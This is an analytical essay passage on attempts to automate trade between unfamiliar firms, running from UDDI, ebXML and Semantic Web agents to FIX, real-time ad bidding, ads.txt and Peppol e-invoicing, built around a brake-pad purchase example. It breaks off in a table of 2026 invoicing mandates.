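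The plan started modestly. A directory of contact details by industry, much like the Yellow Pages, would open at once, and a test registry with details of each firm's electronic trading abilities would follow within 30 days, according to the Los Angeles Times' *IBM, Microsoft, Ariba Team Up*. A full entry had several levels. In outline, an entry for an invented pad manufacturer could look like this:

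```
businessEntity       Example Brake Company, with contact details
  category           NAICS 336340 (motor vehicle brake systems)
  businessService    Orders for brake pads
    bindingTemplate  https://orders.example.com/pads
      tModel         identifier of the order message's specification
```

The category comes from a standard list of industries, so the wholesaler's program can look up every maker of brake systems. The `bindingTemplate` gives the address where the program should send an order. The `tModel` identifies a technical specification, such as a WSDL file. If a whole industry used one specification for orders, every seller's entry would carry the same identifier, and a program written for that specification could order from any of them.

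If each seller had its own specification, the program could find a seller's address but could not use it until a programmer had read the specification and written the connection, which is roughly what a supplier did with an EDI implementation guide. UDDI could point to a shared vocabulary but could not supply one. The entry also left out the price of the pads, whether they were in stock, and whether the firm had ever delivered on time, which were the things the wholesaler most wanted to know about an unfamiliar seller.

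UDDI and ebXML could be combined. OASIS (2004) published a note on using a UDDI registry to find a firm's ebXML profile. In its scenario, Company B finds and fetches Company A's profile in five steps and can then begin to negotiate. The note does not cover what happens after discovery.

### The closure of the public registry

IBM, Microsoft, SAP and the Japanese telephone company NTT each ran a synchronized copy of the public UDDI Business Registry (UBR). Asked in March 2004 for an example of long-term use, a UDDI practitioner wrote in *Production UDDI?* that the registry was an obvious one, except that its data could not be trusted because many people had filled it with test entries while learning to use web services. In December 2005 Matthew Dovey of Oxford University tried to open an account on Microsoft's copy but did not receive the verification e-mail. All the copies had been broken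 the last time he tried the registry. He asked whether it was dead, and Rogers (2005), in *Is the UBR dead?*, replied with a link to the notice of its closure.

IBM, Microsoft and SAP stopped accepting entries to the UDDI Business Registry on 12 January 2006. Their joint explanation, *UDDI Business Registry Shutdown and Transition*, describes the registry's primary goal as proving that the UDDI specifications were robust and that different companies' implementations worked together. The companies wrote that this goal "was met and far exceeded", noting that the registry had run for five years and managed more than 50,000 entries, and that several vendors now included UDDI in their products.

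The operators of the public UDDI registry described it as an experiment, which Stefan Tilkov, a software consultant, called an "absolutely stunning example of 'spin'". His *UDDI R.I.P* argues that the directory had only ever contained programmers' first exercises and other rubbish, and that the operators declared it an experiment after it had failed too badly to ignore. He did not count the entries, and "only ever" is probably too strong. But *Shutdown of UDDI Public Registry*, written by a Microsoft employee when the registry closed, gives a milder version of the same story and calls it a tragedy of the commons. Anyone could publish, but nobody funded the registry directly, so nobody checked the entries or removed the dead ones.

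The sponsors' statement holds up on the engineering. The Microsoft author agrees that the companies had clearly shown their registries working together, and recalls that this was only a vision four years earlier. The 50,000 entries are weaker evidence, since a test entry counts the same as a real supplier, and the three companies gave no figures for working services or purchases. The launch announcements had promised a place where buyers would find sellers. The registry failed by that standard, and Tilkov's charge that the sponsors changed the goal afterwards seems fair.

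It is harder to say whether better data would have saved UDDI. The Microsoft author guessed that future public registries would charge a fee and guarantee the quality of their listings. Price-comparison sites give this some support, because shops that paid for each click had a reason to keep their lists accurate. But shops paid because shoppers were already there, while few buyers were probably searching UDDI or FIPA's directories. A pad manufacturer therefore had little reason to update its UDDI entry, and the stale entries gave buyers no reason to search.

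Jason Bloomberg, another ZapThink analyst, thought the idea itself was wrong. In Computerwoche's *Microsoft, IBM, SAP discontinue UDDI registry effort*, he said UDDI assumed that companies could publish how they wanted to interact and that others could use this information to start a relationship. He said companies do not do business that way because "there's always a human element to establishing a relationship". People buy from unknown sellers on eBay every day, so this is not true of all commerce, but it fits UDDI well. Firms have long found suppliers through telephone directories, which don't vouch for anyone, but a clerk then calls the supplier, asks for references and places a small trial order. UDDI was meant to remove the clerk and had nothing to replace those checks.

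UDDI lasted a little longer inside firms. Tilkov (2004), in *Is UDDI a failure?*, agreed that the public registry was a failure but strongly defended UDDI as a catalogue of services within a company or a group of trusted partners. In 2010 he withdrew that defence. He now thought the 420-page specification made a simple job complicated, and found that any useful application needed changes that other registries could not interpret. No vendor cared about UDDI any more.

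### The parts that lived on

The messaging service did much better than the rest of ebXML. The English health service built it into the Spine, the system that connects its regional networks with national services such as electronic prescriptions and hospital bookings. According to a case study quoted by Cover Pages, traffic was expected to exceed five billion messages a year by 2010. Norway used ebXML for health insurance, according to Webber, and the American Centers for Disease Control used it to send health surveillance data, according to CRN. The U.S. Department of Defense added ebXML messaging to its online purchasing site, which had handled $188 million of transactions in 2003. In Hong Kong, shipping companies used it to declare dangerous goods to the government, and Sony Music and the record shop HMV used it for orders of CDs, DVDs and similar goods.

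In nearly all of these cases a government or a large organisation decided who could join and which documents they would send. Participants had no need to discover trading partners. They used ebXML for provable delivery, which EDI users had bought from value-added networks, but over the cheaper internet. The registry filled a similar niche in hospitals, which adopted it under a health industry specification called XDS to store and share patients' documents. OASIS later developed the messaging service into a version called AS4, which Peppol, the European network for electronic invoices, uses today.

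The business documents had their own afterlife. Since neither X12 nor EDIFACT used XML, an OASIS committee under Bosak wrote the Universal Business Language (UBL), a set of XML formats for orders, invoices and similar documents. UN/CEFACT said in 2003 that it wanted UBL as the foundation of its own documents. In UBL the line for the brake pads looks roughly like this:

```
<cac:LineItem>
  <cbc:ID>1</cbc:ID>
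  <cbc:Quantity unitCode="SET">500</cbc:Quantity>
  <cac:Price>
    <cbc:PriceAmount currencyID="USD">12.40</cbc:PriceAmount>
  </cac:Price>
  <cac:Item>
    <cbc:Name>Brake pad set BPX-118</cbc:Name>
  </cac:Item>
</cac:LineItem>
```

In UBL the currency is explicit, and a person can follow the line without a manual. UBL also has a place for the number of pads in a set, but the manufacturer has to fill it in, and the wholesaler's program has to be written to read it. Firms that adopted UBL still argued over which codes and optional fields to allow, as EDI users had over their guides. Wilcox thought these debates showed how much complexity and "particularity" any standard for trade has to handle.

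## The Semantic Web: putting the meaning into the data

Even with UBL, a programmer has to learn what each field means before a program can use it. The Semantic Web was a plan to publish definitions on the web, so that a program that encountered an unfamiliar term could look it up and reason from the definition.

### Pete's and Lucy's agents

Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web in 1989, presented the plan with James Hendler, who ran agent research at DARPA, and Ora Lassila of Nokia. Their 2001 *Scientific American* article, *The Semantic Web*, begins with a brother and sister, Pete and Lucy, whose mother needs regular physiotherapy.

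Lucy's agent collects the prescription from the doctor's agent. It looks for well-rated clinics within 20 miles that accept the mother's insurance, and compares their free appointments with Pete's and Lucy's diaries. Pete dislikes the result because the hospital is across town and he would have to drive home in rush hour, so he has his own agent search again with stricter limits. It finds a closer clinic that is missing from the insurer's list and confirms by other means that the insurance covers it.

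Pete and Lucy approve the plan themselves, so for the appointments their agents are more like assistants than independent buyers. Lucy's agent does make one small purchase in the story without them. A diagram of the steps shows it negotiating and agreeing on a fee with a service that searches for clinics.

The agents can do this without science-fiction artificial intelligence because the clinic's office manager has already used ordinary software to add the meanings to the web page. Berners-Lee and colleagues expected the same kind of markup in online catalogues to help trade. Small businesses would find electronic commerce easier to set up, and firms would no longer have to supply the same data in half a dozen formats or impose their own.

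### A fact that nobody typed in

The basic notation is RDF (Resource Description Framework), which breaks information into three-part statements, much like the subject, verb and object of a simple sentence. Web-style addresses instead of words identify the subject and verb, and also the object unless it is a plain value such as a number. Berners-Lee and colleagues explain why with the example of a firm that hires clowns to deliver balloons to its customers. If the firm's database uses "address" for the place where bills go, some clowns will be sent to post office boxes. Separate identifiers for billing and street addresses prevent a program from confusing the two.

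OWL (Web Ontology Language), which the web's main standards body, the World Wide Web Consortium, published in 2004, adds a way to write ontologies. FIPA's messages had a field that named an ontology, but OWL gave programs a common language for reading one. In the brake-pad case, the relevant statements could look like this:

```
maker:BPX-118      rdf:type             parts:AxleSet .

parts:AxleSet      rdfs:subClassOf      parts:BrakePadSet ,
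                   [ rdf:type owl:Restriction ;
                     owl:onProperty parts:padsPerSet ;
                     owl:hasValue 4 ] .

wholesaler:PadSet  owl:equivalentClass  parts:AxleSet .
```

The letters before each colon abbreviate a web address. The first statement comes from the manufacturer's page, the second from an ontology that a trade association might publish, and the last from the wholesaler. A reasoner, a program that draws logical conclusions from such statements, can now work as follows:

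1. BPX-118 is an axle set.
2. Every axle set belongs to the class of things that have four pads per set.
3. Therefore BPX-118 has four pads per set.
4. The wholesaler's class "pad set" has exactly the same members as "axle set", so BPX-118 is also the kind of product that the wholesaler's program is looking for.

The manufacturer never entered that a set contains four pads. With EDI, somebody at the wholesaler had to look that up in a catalogue, but a Semantic Web program can work out that 500 sets are 2,000 pads.

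A false statement can lead the reasoner to a false conclusion. If the manufacturer calls its product an axle set but packs two pads in the box, the reasoner still infers four. If the manufacturer's page also lists two pads, the reasoner may accept both figures, because OWL lets a property have several values unless the ontology rules that out. If it does, the reasoner detects a contradiction but cannot determine which statement is wrong.

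### Describing a service and matching it to a request

RDF and OWL describe things. To buy something, an agent also needs a description of the service that sells it, and several research groups worked on these "semantic web services". One of the main formats was OWL-S, whose designers explain it in Martin, Paolucci and colleagues, in *Bringing Semantics to Web Services*. An OWL-S description has three parts:

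| Part | What it covers | For a brake-pad seller |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | What the service does | Inputs: part number and quantity. Outputs: a brake pad set and a delivery date. Precondition: the buyer has a valid account. Effects: the buyer owes the price, and the pads change owner |
| Process | The steps and their order | Check the stock, place the order, confirm the date |
| Grounding | How to call the service | Each step corresponds to an operation in the seller's WSDL file |

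A UDDI entry had no place for most of the profile. Paolucci, Kawamura and colleagues pointed out in *Semantic Matching of Web Services Capabilities* (2002) that a program could search UDDI for a company name or an industry code, but not for a service that sells cars. They built a matchmaker on top of UDDI that used DAML-S, the predecessor of OWL-S. The buyer's program describes the service it is looking for, and the matchmaker compares that description with every seller's profile.

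For each output that the buyer wants, the matchmaker looks for the seller's closest output in the ontology and grades the pair:

- **Exact:** the two classes are the same, or the requested class stands directly below the advertised one.
- **Plug-in:** the advertised class is more general than the requested one, by more than one step.
- **Subsumes:** the advertised class is more specific than the requested one, so the seller can meet only part of the request.
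- **Fail:** neither class contains the other.

Suppose an ontology divides car parts into brake parts and others, and brake parts into brake discs and brake pad sets. Ceramic pad sets are one kind of brake pad set. The wholesaler's program asks for a brake pad set:

| Seller advertises | Position in the ontology | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Brake pad set | The same class | Exact |
| Brake part | One step above | Exact |
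| Car part | Two steps above | Plug-in |
| Ceramic pad set | One step below | Subsumes |
| Brake disc | Beside it | Fail |

If the wholesaler also wants a delivery date and the general car-parts shop offers one, that pair is an exact match, but the shop's overall grade is still plug-in because a seller's overall grade is the lowest of its pairs' grades. The matchmaker then checks that everything the seller needs as input, such as a part number and a quantity, matches something the buyer can supply. It ranks sellers by their outputs and uses the inputs only to break ties.

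The ranking may not suit the wholesaler. Ceramic pads might be acceptable, yet their seller ranks below a general shop that may not stock pads at all. The second row is odder, because a firm that sells only brake discs can advertise "brake parts" and get the same grade as a real pad maker. Paolucci and colleagues assumed that a seller who advertises a class can supply every type directly below it. They knew that sellers might try to attract more requests by describing themselves too broadly, and expected lower grades to discourage this, but advertising one level up doesn't lower the grade.

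Results also depended on how carefully somebody had built the ontology. One programmer had listed "digital camera" and "digital camera with flash" side by side as two kinds of camera. As a result, a buyer who asked for a digital camera with flash was matched with a seller of cameras in general but not with a seller of digital cameras. In the mailing-list message *Re: Matchmaking and subsume/plugin filters*, Paolucci (2004) replied that the ontology was wrong, since a digital camera with a flash is a kind of digital camera. Evan Wallace, an engineer at the American standards institute NIST, asked how Paolucci planned to reduce false matches, and whether this would take more detailed ontologies or an accepted language for preconditions and effects.

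Even a perfect match would not give the wholesaler a price. In the workshop proceedings *Service Matchmaking and Resource Retrieval in the Semantic Web* (2007), Kopecký, Simperl and Fensel explain that a grocer will describe its service as "selling groceries" rather than list every fruit with today's price. A hotel with a few dozen rooms has thousands of combinations of room and date to offer. They proposed an extra step in which the buyer's software asks each promising seller what it has, but their solution was still at an early stage. That step would have required sellers' services to answer in terms the buyer's program understood.

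### What the tests showed

*Evaluation of Semantic Service Discovery*, a survey of the field, found that researchers had put surprisingly little effort into testing their methods. The Semantic Web Services Challenge, a series of workshops that began in 2006, tried to change that. Its rule, "no participation without invocation", required each team's software to exchange correct messages with working web services.

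*SWS Challenge*, by Petrie, Lausen and Zaremba, describes tasks that were close to ordinary business. In one, a customer called Blue sent purchase orders in the format of RosettaNet, a set of standards used mainly in the electronics industry, to a company called Moon, whose older systems used their own formats. Teams had to write software to connect the two systems, then adapt it when the organisers changed the message format or allowed several items in one order. In the other task, software had to choose among five shipping companies by destination, weight and price, then order the shipment. One shipper gave its price only on request.

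Six teams took part in the first year. Three of them, from Milan, Jena and the Irish-Austrian institute DERI, had solved the most problems by early 2007. An IBM team that used ordinary web programming without semantic descriptions had almost finished the first task. This mildly supports the semantic approach, but a comparison of six teams with different skills and amounts of time can't support a firm conclusion.

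The first year's lessons were less encouraging for trade between strangers. Petrie, Margaria and colleagues report in *Status, Perspectives and Lessons Learned So Far* that one team's system adapted to the changed orders almost automatically, while at least two others needed manual work once an order could contain several items. RosettaNet allowed an address both for the whole order and for each item, and it was unclear which one counted. Two teams might also use the same field differently. The organisers had described the tasks in English, and found that a good part of solving a problem was translating its description into formal terms. People did this translation, and once they had worked out what a shipper's weight limits meant, the software could apply them.

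A second contest measured how well matchmakers ranked services. *5th International Semantic Service Selection Contest* (Klusch, König-Ries and colleagues, 2013) describes the 2012 round, which tested ten matchmakers on 1,083 OWL-S services and 42 requests. The main measure, average precision, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant services appear nearer the top of a matchmaker's list.

| Type of matchmaker | Best average precision |
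|---|---|
| Logic combined with text comparison and machine learning | 0.92 |
| Logic combined with other methods, without learning | 0.88 |
| No logical inference (text comparison and distances in the ontology) | 0.86 |
| Classed by the organisers as logic-based | 0.76 |

The 0.76 overstates how well logic performed, because that system used logical rules only as a filter and passed the remaining services to a combined matchmaker. A system that relied on logic throughout scored 0.61, and comparing text alone did little better, at 0.67. Klusch explains in *The S3 Contest* that human users judged which services were relevant, and that a service counted as relevant if at least one of them thought so. The scores therefore measure agreement with people's sense of what is useful, which may favour methods that tolerate near misses.

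Klusch and colleagues also give an example of a task most of these systems could not handle. A program needs a service that opens a closed door. One service opens doors and another closes them, but both take a door as input and return nothing, so a matchmaker that compares only inputs and outputs cannot distinguish them. In trade, placing an order and cancelling one could likewise both take an order number and return a confirmation. OWL-S descriptions could include effects that would show the difference, but only about 15% of the services in the test collection included preconditions and effects.

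Outside such collections there was very little to match. In the 2007 workshop proceedings, Xing and Klusch describe a search engine they built to find semantic service descriptions on the public web. Between January and July 2007 its crawler followed about 11.2 million links, and the engine also queried Google and other indexes. It found 1,439 descriptions, but all except 65 belonged to test collections. About a sixth of the 65 concerned travel, so an agent looking for a trip would have had around eleven services to choose from. The search could not reach private company repositories, but neither could an agent from an unfamiliar firm.

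### Lies, laziness and false deductions

Critics had doubted from the start that enough people would describe their pages properly. The writer Cory Doctorow argued in the essay *Metacrap* (2001) that people lie when it brings them visitors, do not bother when it brings them nothing, and make mistakes even when they try. Sellers on eBay lose money if buyers cannot find their goods, yet Doctorow found listings for "Plam Pilots". A dishonest pad manufacturer could mark its pads as fitting every car on the road.

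Berners-Lee and colleagues had foreseen false statements. They wanted agents to be suspicious of claims until they had checked the source, and to rely on digital signatures, which prove who published a statement. A service could also send a proof listing the steps from its data to its answer, which the buyer's computer could verify. This would help the wholesaler detect an impostor or a faulty inference. But if the manufacturer itself signs a false claim that its pads fit every car, the signature and the proof will both be valid, and the wholesaler will still get the wrong pads.

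In *The Semantic Web, Syllogism, and Worldview* (2003), the internet writer Clay Shirky criticised the Semantic Web's reliance on strict deduction. He argued that people seldom draw useful conclusions this way, because most statements are true only in some contexts. If a machine is told that Shirky lives in Brooklyn and that people who live in Brooklyn speak with a Brooklyn accent, it will conclude that Shirky has one. A person would understand that the second statement is a loose generalisation.

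This objection is convincing for general knowledge but weaker for catalogues. "An axle set has four pads" is a definition that an industry can adopt, and deductions from it are safe as long as firms stick to it. Biomedical researchers did agree on vocabularies for diseases, genes and drugs, and use hundreds of them. Other trade rules have exceptions. A rule that a pad fits all cars of one model will fail for the year the factory changed the brakes, until somebody notices the exception and adds it.

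In *The Semantic Web Revisited*, Shadbolt, Berners-Lee and Hall (2006) admitted that the idea was still largely unrealised, and that shopping bots were handmade for particular tasks and could do little with other kinds of data. They argued that agents can flourish only once standards are well established, and that the standards for shared meaning had made steady progress. A year later, Hendler asked in an editorial title, "Where are all the intelligent agents?" According to Kirrane's *Intelligent Software Web Agents* (2021), Hendler thought the infrastructure agents needed to exchange information was already available, although the agents had not appeared. If so, missing standards could no longer fully explain their absence.

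Kirrane compared the 2001 scenario with the standards and research that had appeared since. Much of the research proposed languages and ontologies without building a prototype, and few studies tested speed, scale or reliability. The field had also largely stopped working on agents. An earlier analysis by Kirrane and others used three tools to list the top 40 topics in papers from 2006 to 2015, and agents appeared on none of the lists. Kirrane recommended better benchmarks and a reference architecture, a common design showing how the parts fit together. These would help researchers compare their work, but ebXML had a detailed architecture and few firms used all of it.

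In the 2007 workshop proceedings, Agre and colleagues gave more practical reasons why firms made little use of semantic services. They wrote that OWL-S and its European rival WSMO were very complex, that mature tools and standard ontologies for particular industries were missing, and that nobody had built pilot applications to show the benefit for everyday needs. The lack of pilot applications may also explain the other problems, since companies would have had a motive to improve the tools if customers had wanted the results.

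### Who pays for the markup?

In the 2001 scenario the clinic's office manager does extra work, and the benefit goes first to Lucy. The clinic gains only if people like Lucy already have agents that read its markup. A pad manufacturer that needed five minutes to describe each of the 2,000 parts in its catalogue would spend about 167 hours, or four working weeks, on markup that brought in no orders until buyers' agents existed. Software companies have little reason to build those agents while there are few catalogues to read. UDDI had suffered from the same deadlock, and the Semantic Web had no large customer to break it by demanding the markup, as hubs had done with EDI.

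Search engines eventually played a similar role, with a reward instead of a threat. In 2011 Google, Microsoft and Yahoo launched schema.org, a shared vocabulary for describing products, events, recipes and similar things on web pages. Google uses such markup to show a price, a star rating or a stock notice directly in its search results, a feature called rich snippets. A shop that adds the markup can get a more noticeable listing from the search engine its customers already use, whether or not anyone ever builds an agent. The markup for the brake pads is short:

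```
{
  "@type": "Product",
  "name": "Brake pad set BPX-118",
  "offers": {
    "@type": "Offer",
    "price": "12.40",
    "priceCurrency": "USD",
    "availability": "InStock"
  }
}
```

This notation is JSON-LD, a way of writing RDF in JSON, the data format that most web programmers use every day. Hogan, Lassila and Hendler report in *Unrethinking the Semantic Web* that by August 2026 it was on most of the websites that the survey firm W3Techs monitors. That figure does not show how much of the markup is useful for buying. A site counts even if it marks up only its own name and logo, and the survey covers blogs and newspapers as well as shops.

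In 2003, Shirky expected machine-readable data to spread in roughly this way, bit by bit, where it served somebody's own interest, and without a grand shared ontology. Schema.org also reduces the problem Doctorow raised, because the search engine can compare the markup with the visible page and withdraw the better listing from a shop that cheats.

This left out much of the original plan. A search engine looks for fields it knows and needs no chain of deductions. Publishers have most reason to fill in the fields that search engines display, which include the price and the stock but usually not the number of pads in a set. A program can find what the shop offers in the markup, but not how to place an order or whether the seller will take back pads that do not fit.

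### The 2026 reassessment

Two of the three authors of the 2001 article, Hendler and Lassila, returned to it on its twenty-fifth anniversary with Aidan Hogan of the University of Chile. The three quote a description of the Semantic Web as a "catastrophically successful failure" and add "so far". Among the successes they count:

- Knowledge graphs, large networks of linked facts, at companies such as Amazon. The open graph Wikidata describes more than 100 million things and supplies Wikipedia with fact boxes.
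- Page markup, including JSON-LD and schema.org.
- The shared vocabularies of biomedicine, which help with diagnosis and drug discovery.
- Software for storing and reasoning over such data, some of which runs on every Samsung Galaxy S25 phone.

Most of these uses do for people or a single company's software what the 2001 article proposed doing for independent agents, and none of them is a purchase between strangers.

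Hogan and colleagues argue that agents were largely ignored or forgotten because of timing. In 2001 artificial intelligence was near the end of its second "winter", a period of low funding and interest. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the original article, which promised that agents would not need advanced AI because the meaning would already be in the data. If the winter mattered that much, the promise was too optimistic. Hogan and colleagues nearly concede this. They now think that agents built purely on formal logic are less feasible than they once seemed, and favour combining logic with the neural networks behind language models.

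They list five things that Pete and Lucy would still need:

1. Full access to their own personal data.
2. Control over which of that data their agents may use, and under what policies.
3. Agents that can use the data within those policies to decide and act for them on the web.
4. Agents that can do the same when dealing with other agents.
5. Agents that earn trust by being reliable, effective and loyal to their users, and by being able to check and explain their work.

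Hogan and colleagues write that today's "agentic" systems do not really have the independence that the third and fourth conditions require. That seems too harsh for 2026, when LLM agents carry out long tasks without supervision. But the first two conditions depend on who holds people's data, and a more capable model does not change that.

Others also link the old research to the new agents. In the interview *From the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2026), the interviewer suggested to Lassila that language models had achieved a version of the 2001 goal by a completely different technical path. Polleres, Bauer and colleagues argue in *On the historic roots of Agentic AI in Semantic Web Services* (2026) that methods from semantic web services could still help today's agents, and that some of the old challenges remain unsolved. Hogan and colleagues expect that finding, calling and combining services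 will cause trouble again.

The five conditions all concern the buyer. A car-parts wholesaler already controls its own data and can set its own limits, so it would meet the first two today. It would still need a manufacturer willing to publish prices and accept orders from an unknown program, and none of the conditions would give the manufacturer a reason to do so.

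## Markets where machines do trade by themselves

Firms on stock exchanges, in online advertising and in European invoicing accept messages every day from the computers of firms they have never dealt with, and programs act on most of these messages before anyone reads them. The technology is no more advanced than that of the attempts that stalled, so these markets can help test which of the things missing from those attempts mattered.

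### Shares: FIX and the clearing house

In 1992 the fund manager Fidelity and the investment bank Salomon Brothers began to replace telephone orders for shares with computer messages. Their format became the Financial Information eXchange protocol (FIX), which brokers, funds and exchanges now use around the world. An order for 500 shares of an invented company, at no more than 12.40 dollars each, looks like this without its header and time stamp:

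```
35=D | 11=A118 | 55=XYZ | 54=1 | 38=500 | 40=2 | 44=12.40 | 59=0
```

The number before each equals sign identifies a field. Type D is a new order, A118 is the sender's reference, and XYZ is the share's symbol. The remaining fields specify a purchase (54) of 500 shares (38) with a price limit (40) of 12.40 dollars (44), valid until the end of the day (59). The other computer sends back an execution report that gives the number of shares bought and the price.

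FIX is as terse as X12, and firms still test each new connection against the other side's specification. But shares are easier to trade automatically because every ordinary share in XYZ is the same as every other, so nobody has to look up what a unit contains, as they would with a set of pads.

On a stock exchange, the buyer usually does not know who the seller is. Only member firms, which must meet regulators' capital rules, can trade directly on the exchange, and everyone else trades through them. After the trade, a clearing house, which in the United States is the National Securities Clearing Corporation, becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer. Its members deposit collateral in advance, so if one fails, the other side still gets its money or shares. Since May 2024, most American share trades have settled one business day after the trade. On a typical day in 2025,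 well over ten billion shares changed hands.

A clearing house can promise to deliver shares because it can buy identical ones on the market if a seller defaults. It could not easily do that for one manufacturer's brake pads, and its records would not show whether the pads fit.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a broker, handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012 a fault in its order router, the program that splits customers' orders and sends the pieces to exchanges, cost the firm more than 460 million dollars in 45 minutes. The SEC, the American market regulator, reconstructed what happened in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

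A technician had installed new code on only seven of the eight servers in Knight's order router, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on a function Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. On the eighth server, the switch turned that function back on. The function was supposed to stop sending smaller orders once the customer's order was filled, but in 2005 Knight had moved the counter that told it to stop and had not tested the function afterwards. As a result, 212 customer orders produced more than 4 million trades.

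Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 e-mails that named the old function, but they did not generally read such messages. After the opening, senior staff watched a huge position build up in an account with a 2 million dollar limit. The monitoring program did not display the limit and could not block orders. Technicians then removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which caused the same fault there.

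American brokers already had a duty to prevent this. A rule in force since 2011 requires automatic controls that block duplicate orders and orders beyond a preset amount of capital. Knight paid 12 million dollars to settle the first case under that rule, according to the SEC (2013).

People at Knight were watching, but they could do little while the firm was losing about 10 million dollars a minute. An automatic limit outside the faulty program would have helped more. Suppose the wholesaler's program had a similar fault and repeated its order every second for 45 minutes. It would buy 1.35 million sets of brake pads for 16.7 million dollars. Each order would still be within the limits of 500 sets and 12.40 dollars a set, so only a cap on total spending would stop it.

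The institutions around Knight worked better than its software. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, and Knight had to honour the rest. Some other traders got worse prices than they otherwise would have and some got better ones, but nobody had to argue about who was responsible for a program's orders.

### One advertisement, from bid request to payment

When someone opens a web page, the advertising space on it can go to auction before the page has finished loading. These auctions usually follow OpenRTB, a standard for real-time bidding from IAB Tech Lab, the advertising industry's technical body. In 2022 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, which campaigns against real-time bidding, estimated that it shared data about people in Europe and the United States 178 trillion times a year.

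Suppose the car-parts wholesaler wants to advertise brake pads, and a mechanic opens a page on a car-repair forum. The forum's ad exchange sends a bid request to many bidding programs at once. A shortened version:

```
{ "id": "r81", "at": 1, "tmax": 120,
  "imp": [ { "id": "1", "bidfloor": 1.50,
             "banner": { "w": 300, "h": 250 } } ],
  "site": { "domain": "repairforum.example",
            "publisher": { "id": "4471" } } }
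```

The request offers one space of 300 by 250 pixels. Bidders have 120 milliseconds to answer, and the winner pays what it bid (`"at": 1`). Prices are in dollars per thousand showings, so the minimum of 1.50 dollars is 0.15 cents for this one. The platform that buys advertising for the wholesaler replies:

```
{ "id": "r81", "cur": "USD",
  "seatbid": [ { "seat": "wholesaler",
    "bid": [ { "id": "b7", "impid": "1", "price": 2.40,
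               "adid": "pads-3",
               "nurl": "https://bidder.example/won" } ] } ] }
```

ReklamStore's *Tech Specs for OpenRTB Demand Partners* lists `seat` as the field that identifies the principal, meaning the advertiser or agency for which the platform bids. If the next bid is 2.10 dollars, the wholesaler wins and owes 0.24 cents. The exchange reports the win to the address in `nurl`, and the mechanic's browser loads the advertisement.

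Winning an auction and owing money are separate events. The version of the standard published by IAB Tech Lab (2020) has different notices for a pending result, a billable showing and a loss. Even so, the two sides long disagreed about when an advertisement counted as delivered. According to Index Exchange, an ad exchange, buyers tended to set the terms, so counting methods varied until OpenRTB 2.6 added guidance. Big exchanges also adapt the standard, as EDI hubs do. Google's *OpenRTB Integration* lists the fields its exchange requires and the extensions Google has added.

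After 100,000 showings at this price, the platform owes the exchange 240 dollars. If the exchange keeps 15%, the forum receives 204 dollars, usually weeks later. No clearing house guarantees this payment. When MediaMath, a large buying platform, went bankrupt in 2023, it owed ad exchanges millions of dollars.

The wholesaler and the forum have never been in contact, but a chain of existing contracts connects them. The wholesaler has a contract with its platform, the platform with the exchange, and the exchange with the forum. In the share market, brokers and the clearing house form a similar chain.

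### False sellers and ads.txt

The domain name in a bid request is text that the seller fills in. In 2017 the *Financial Times* searched ad exchanges for its own website and found unauthorised sellers offering display space under its name on ten of them. The newspaper estimated that the false offers were worth about a million pounds a month. Advertisers thought they were paying to reach its readers, but their advertisements appeared elsewhere. Each false sale cost so little that no advertiser had much reason to investigate.

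IAB Tech Lab introduced a remedy in the same year, called ads.txt (authorised digital sellers). The owner of a website puts a text file on its own domain and lists the accounts that may sell its space:

```
adexchange.example, 4471, DIRECT
reseller.example, 9032, RESELLER
```

Before it bids, the wholesaler's platform checks the request against its copy of the forum's file. The request came from exchange account 4471, which the file lists. An impostor would have a different account number and could not add it to the file because it does not control the forum's domain. UDDI had no such check.

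Many sites were slow to add the file until Google announced that, if a site had one, its buying platform would buy the site's ad space only from the sellers listed there. After that, a missing or outdated file could cost a site money.

An ads.txt file shows who is authorised to sell a site's ad space, but not what the buyer gets. An authorised seller can still send bots to the page in place of readers, and checking the file would not reveal this. Similarly, a brake pad manufacturer could publish a list of its distributors, which would help buyers spot a false distributor but not a box with two pads missing.

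### Peppol and compulsory electronic invoices

Peppol began in 2008 as an EU-funded project to make it easier for firms to sell to governments in other countries. It is now an international network for invoices and other business documents. VATupdate's *How do I send a Peppol invoice* (2024) lists four parties to each invoice: the sender, the recipient, and an access point for each, a service provider that connects the firm to the network.

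If the manufacturer and the wholesaler were both Belgian and the price were in euros, the invoice for the brake pads would come to 6,200 euros plus 1,302 euros of value added tax (VAT) at 21%, or 7,502 euros. It would travel like this:

1. The manufacturer's accounting software writes the invoice in UBL and passes it to the manufacturer's access point.
2. The access point checks it against the European invoice standard, which has 58 basic rules and 24 rules on calculation and consistency, according to ARLing's *XRechnung vs Peppol BIS Billing 3.0* (2026). One of them requires the total with VAT to equal the total without VAT plus the VAT.
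3. The access point looks up the wholesaler's identifier, which contains its company number. A central locator leads to a registry entry with the types of document the wholesaler accepts and the address of its access point.
4. The invoice goes to that address over AS4, the descendant of ebXML's messaging service, and the receiving access point returns a signed receipt.
5. The wholesaler's access point delivers the invoice to the wholesaler's software.

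An invoice with a total of 75,020 euros would fail the check in step 2, but an invoice for 600 sets with correct arithmetic would pass, even if only 500 had arrived.

Peppol's registry works where UDDI's public registry did not, but its task is easier because the sender already trades with the company and looks it up by number. Firms also have a reason to keep their entries correct, because otherwise invoices won't reach them.

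According to OpenPeppol, the association behind the Peppol network, access points do not need contracts with one another because each signs the same Service Provider Agreement with the network and is subject to the same regulations. National authorities supervise the providers. *France Becomes Largest Peppol Market* (West, 2026) reports that the tax administration does this in France, where there were 111 access points in July.

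On 30 August 2026 Peppol had 7,118,671 participant identifiers, a quarter more than 30 days earlier. *Peppol Network Passes 7 Million Participants* (West, 2026) attributes 98% of the increase to France. *France now has the highest number of Peppol participants* (sharedserviceslink, 2026) cautions that an identifier is not the same as a business. There is little doubt that France's law caused the increase, since it took effect two days after that count. Belgium also had a record month in December 2025, just before its law took effect.

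The main rules, as they stand in early December 2026, are:

| Where | What the law requires |
|---|---|
| Belgium | Since 1 January 2026, structured invoices for sales between businesses established there, with Peppol's format as the default. The authorities stopped tolerating delays on 31 March, according to EY's *How Belgium’s 2026 e-invoicing mandate will reshape your business* |
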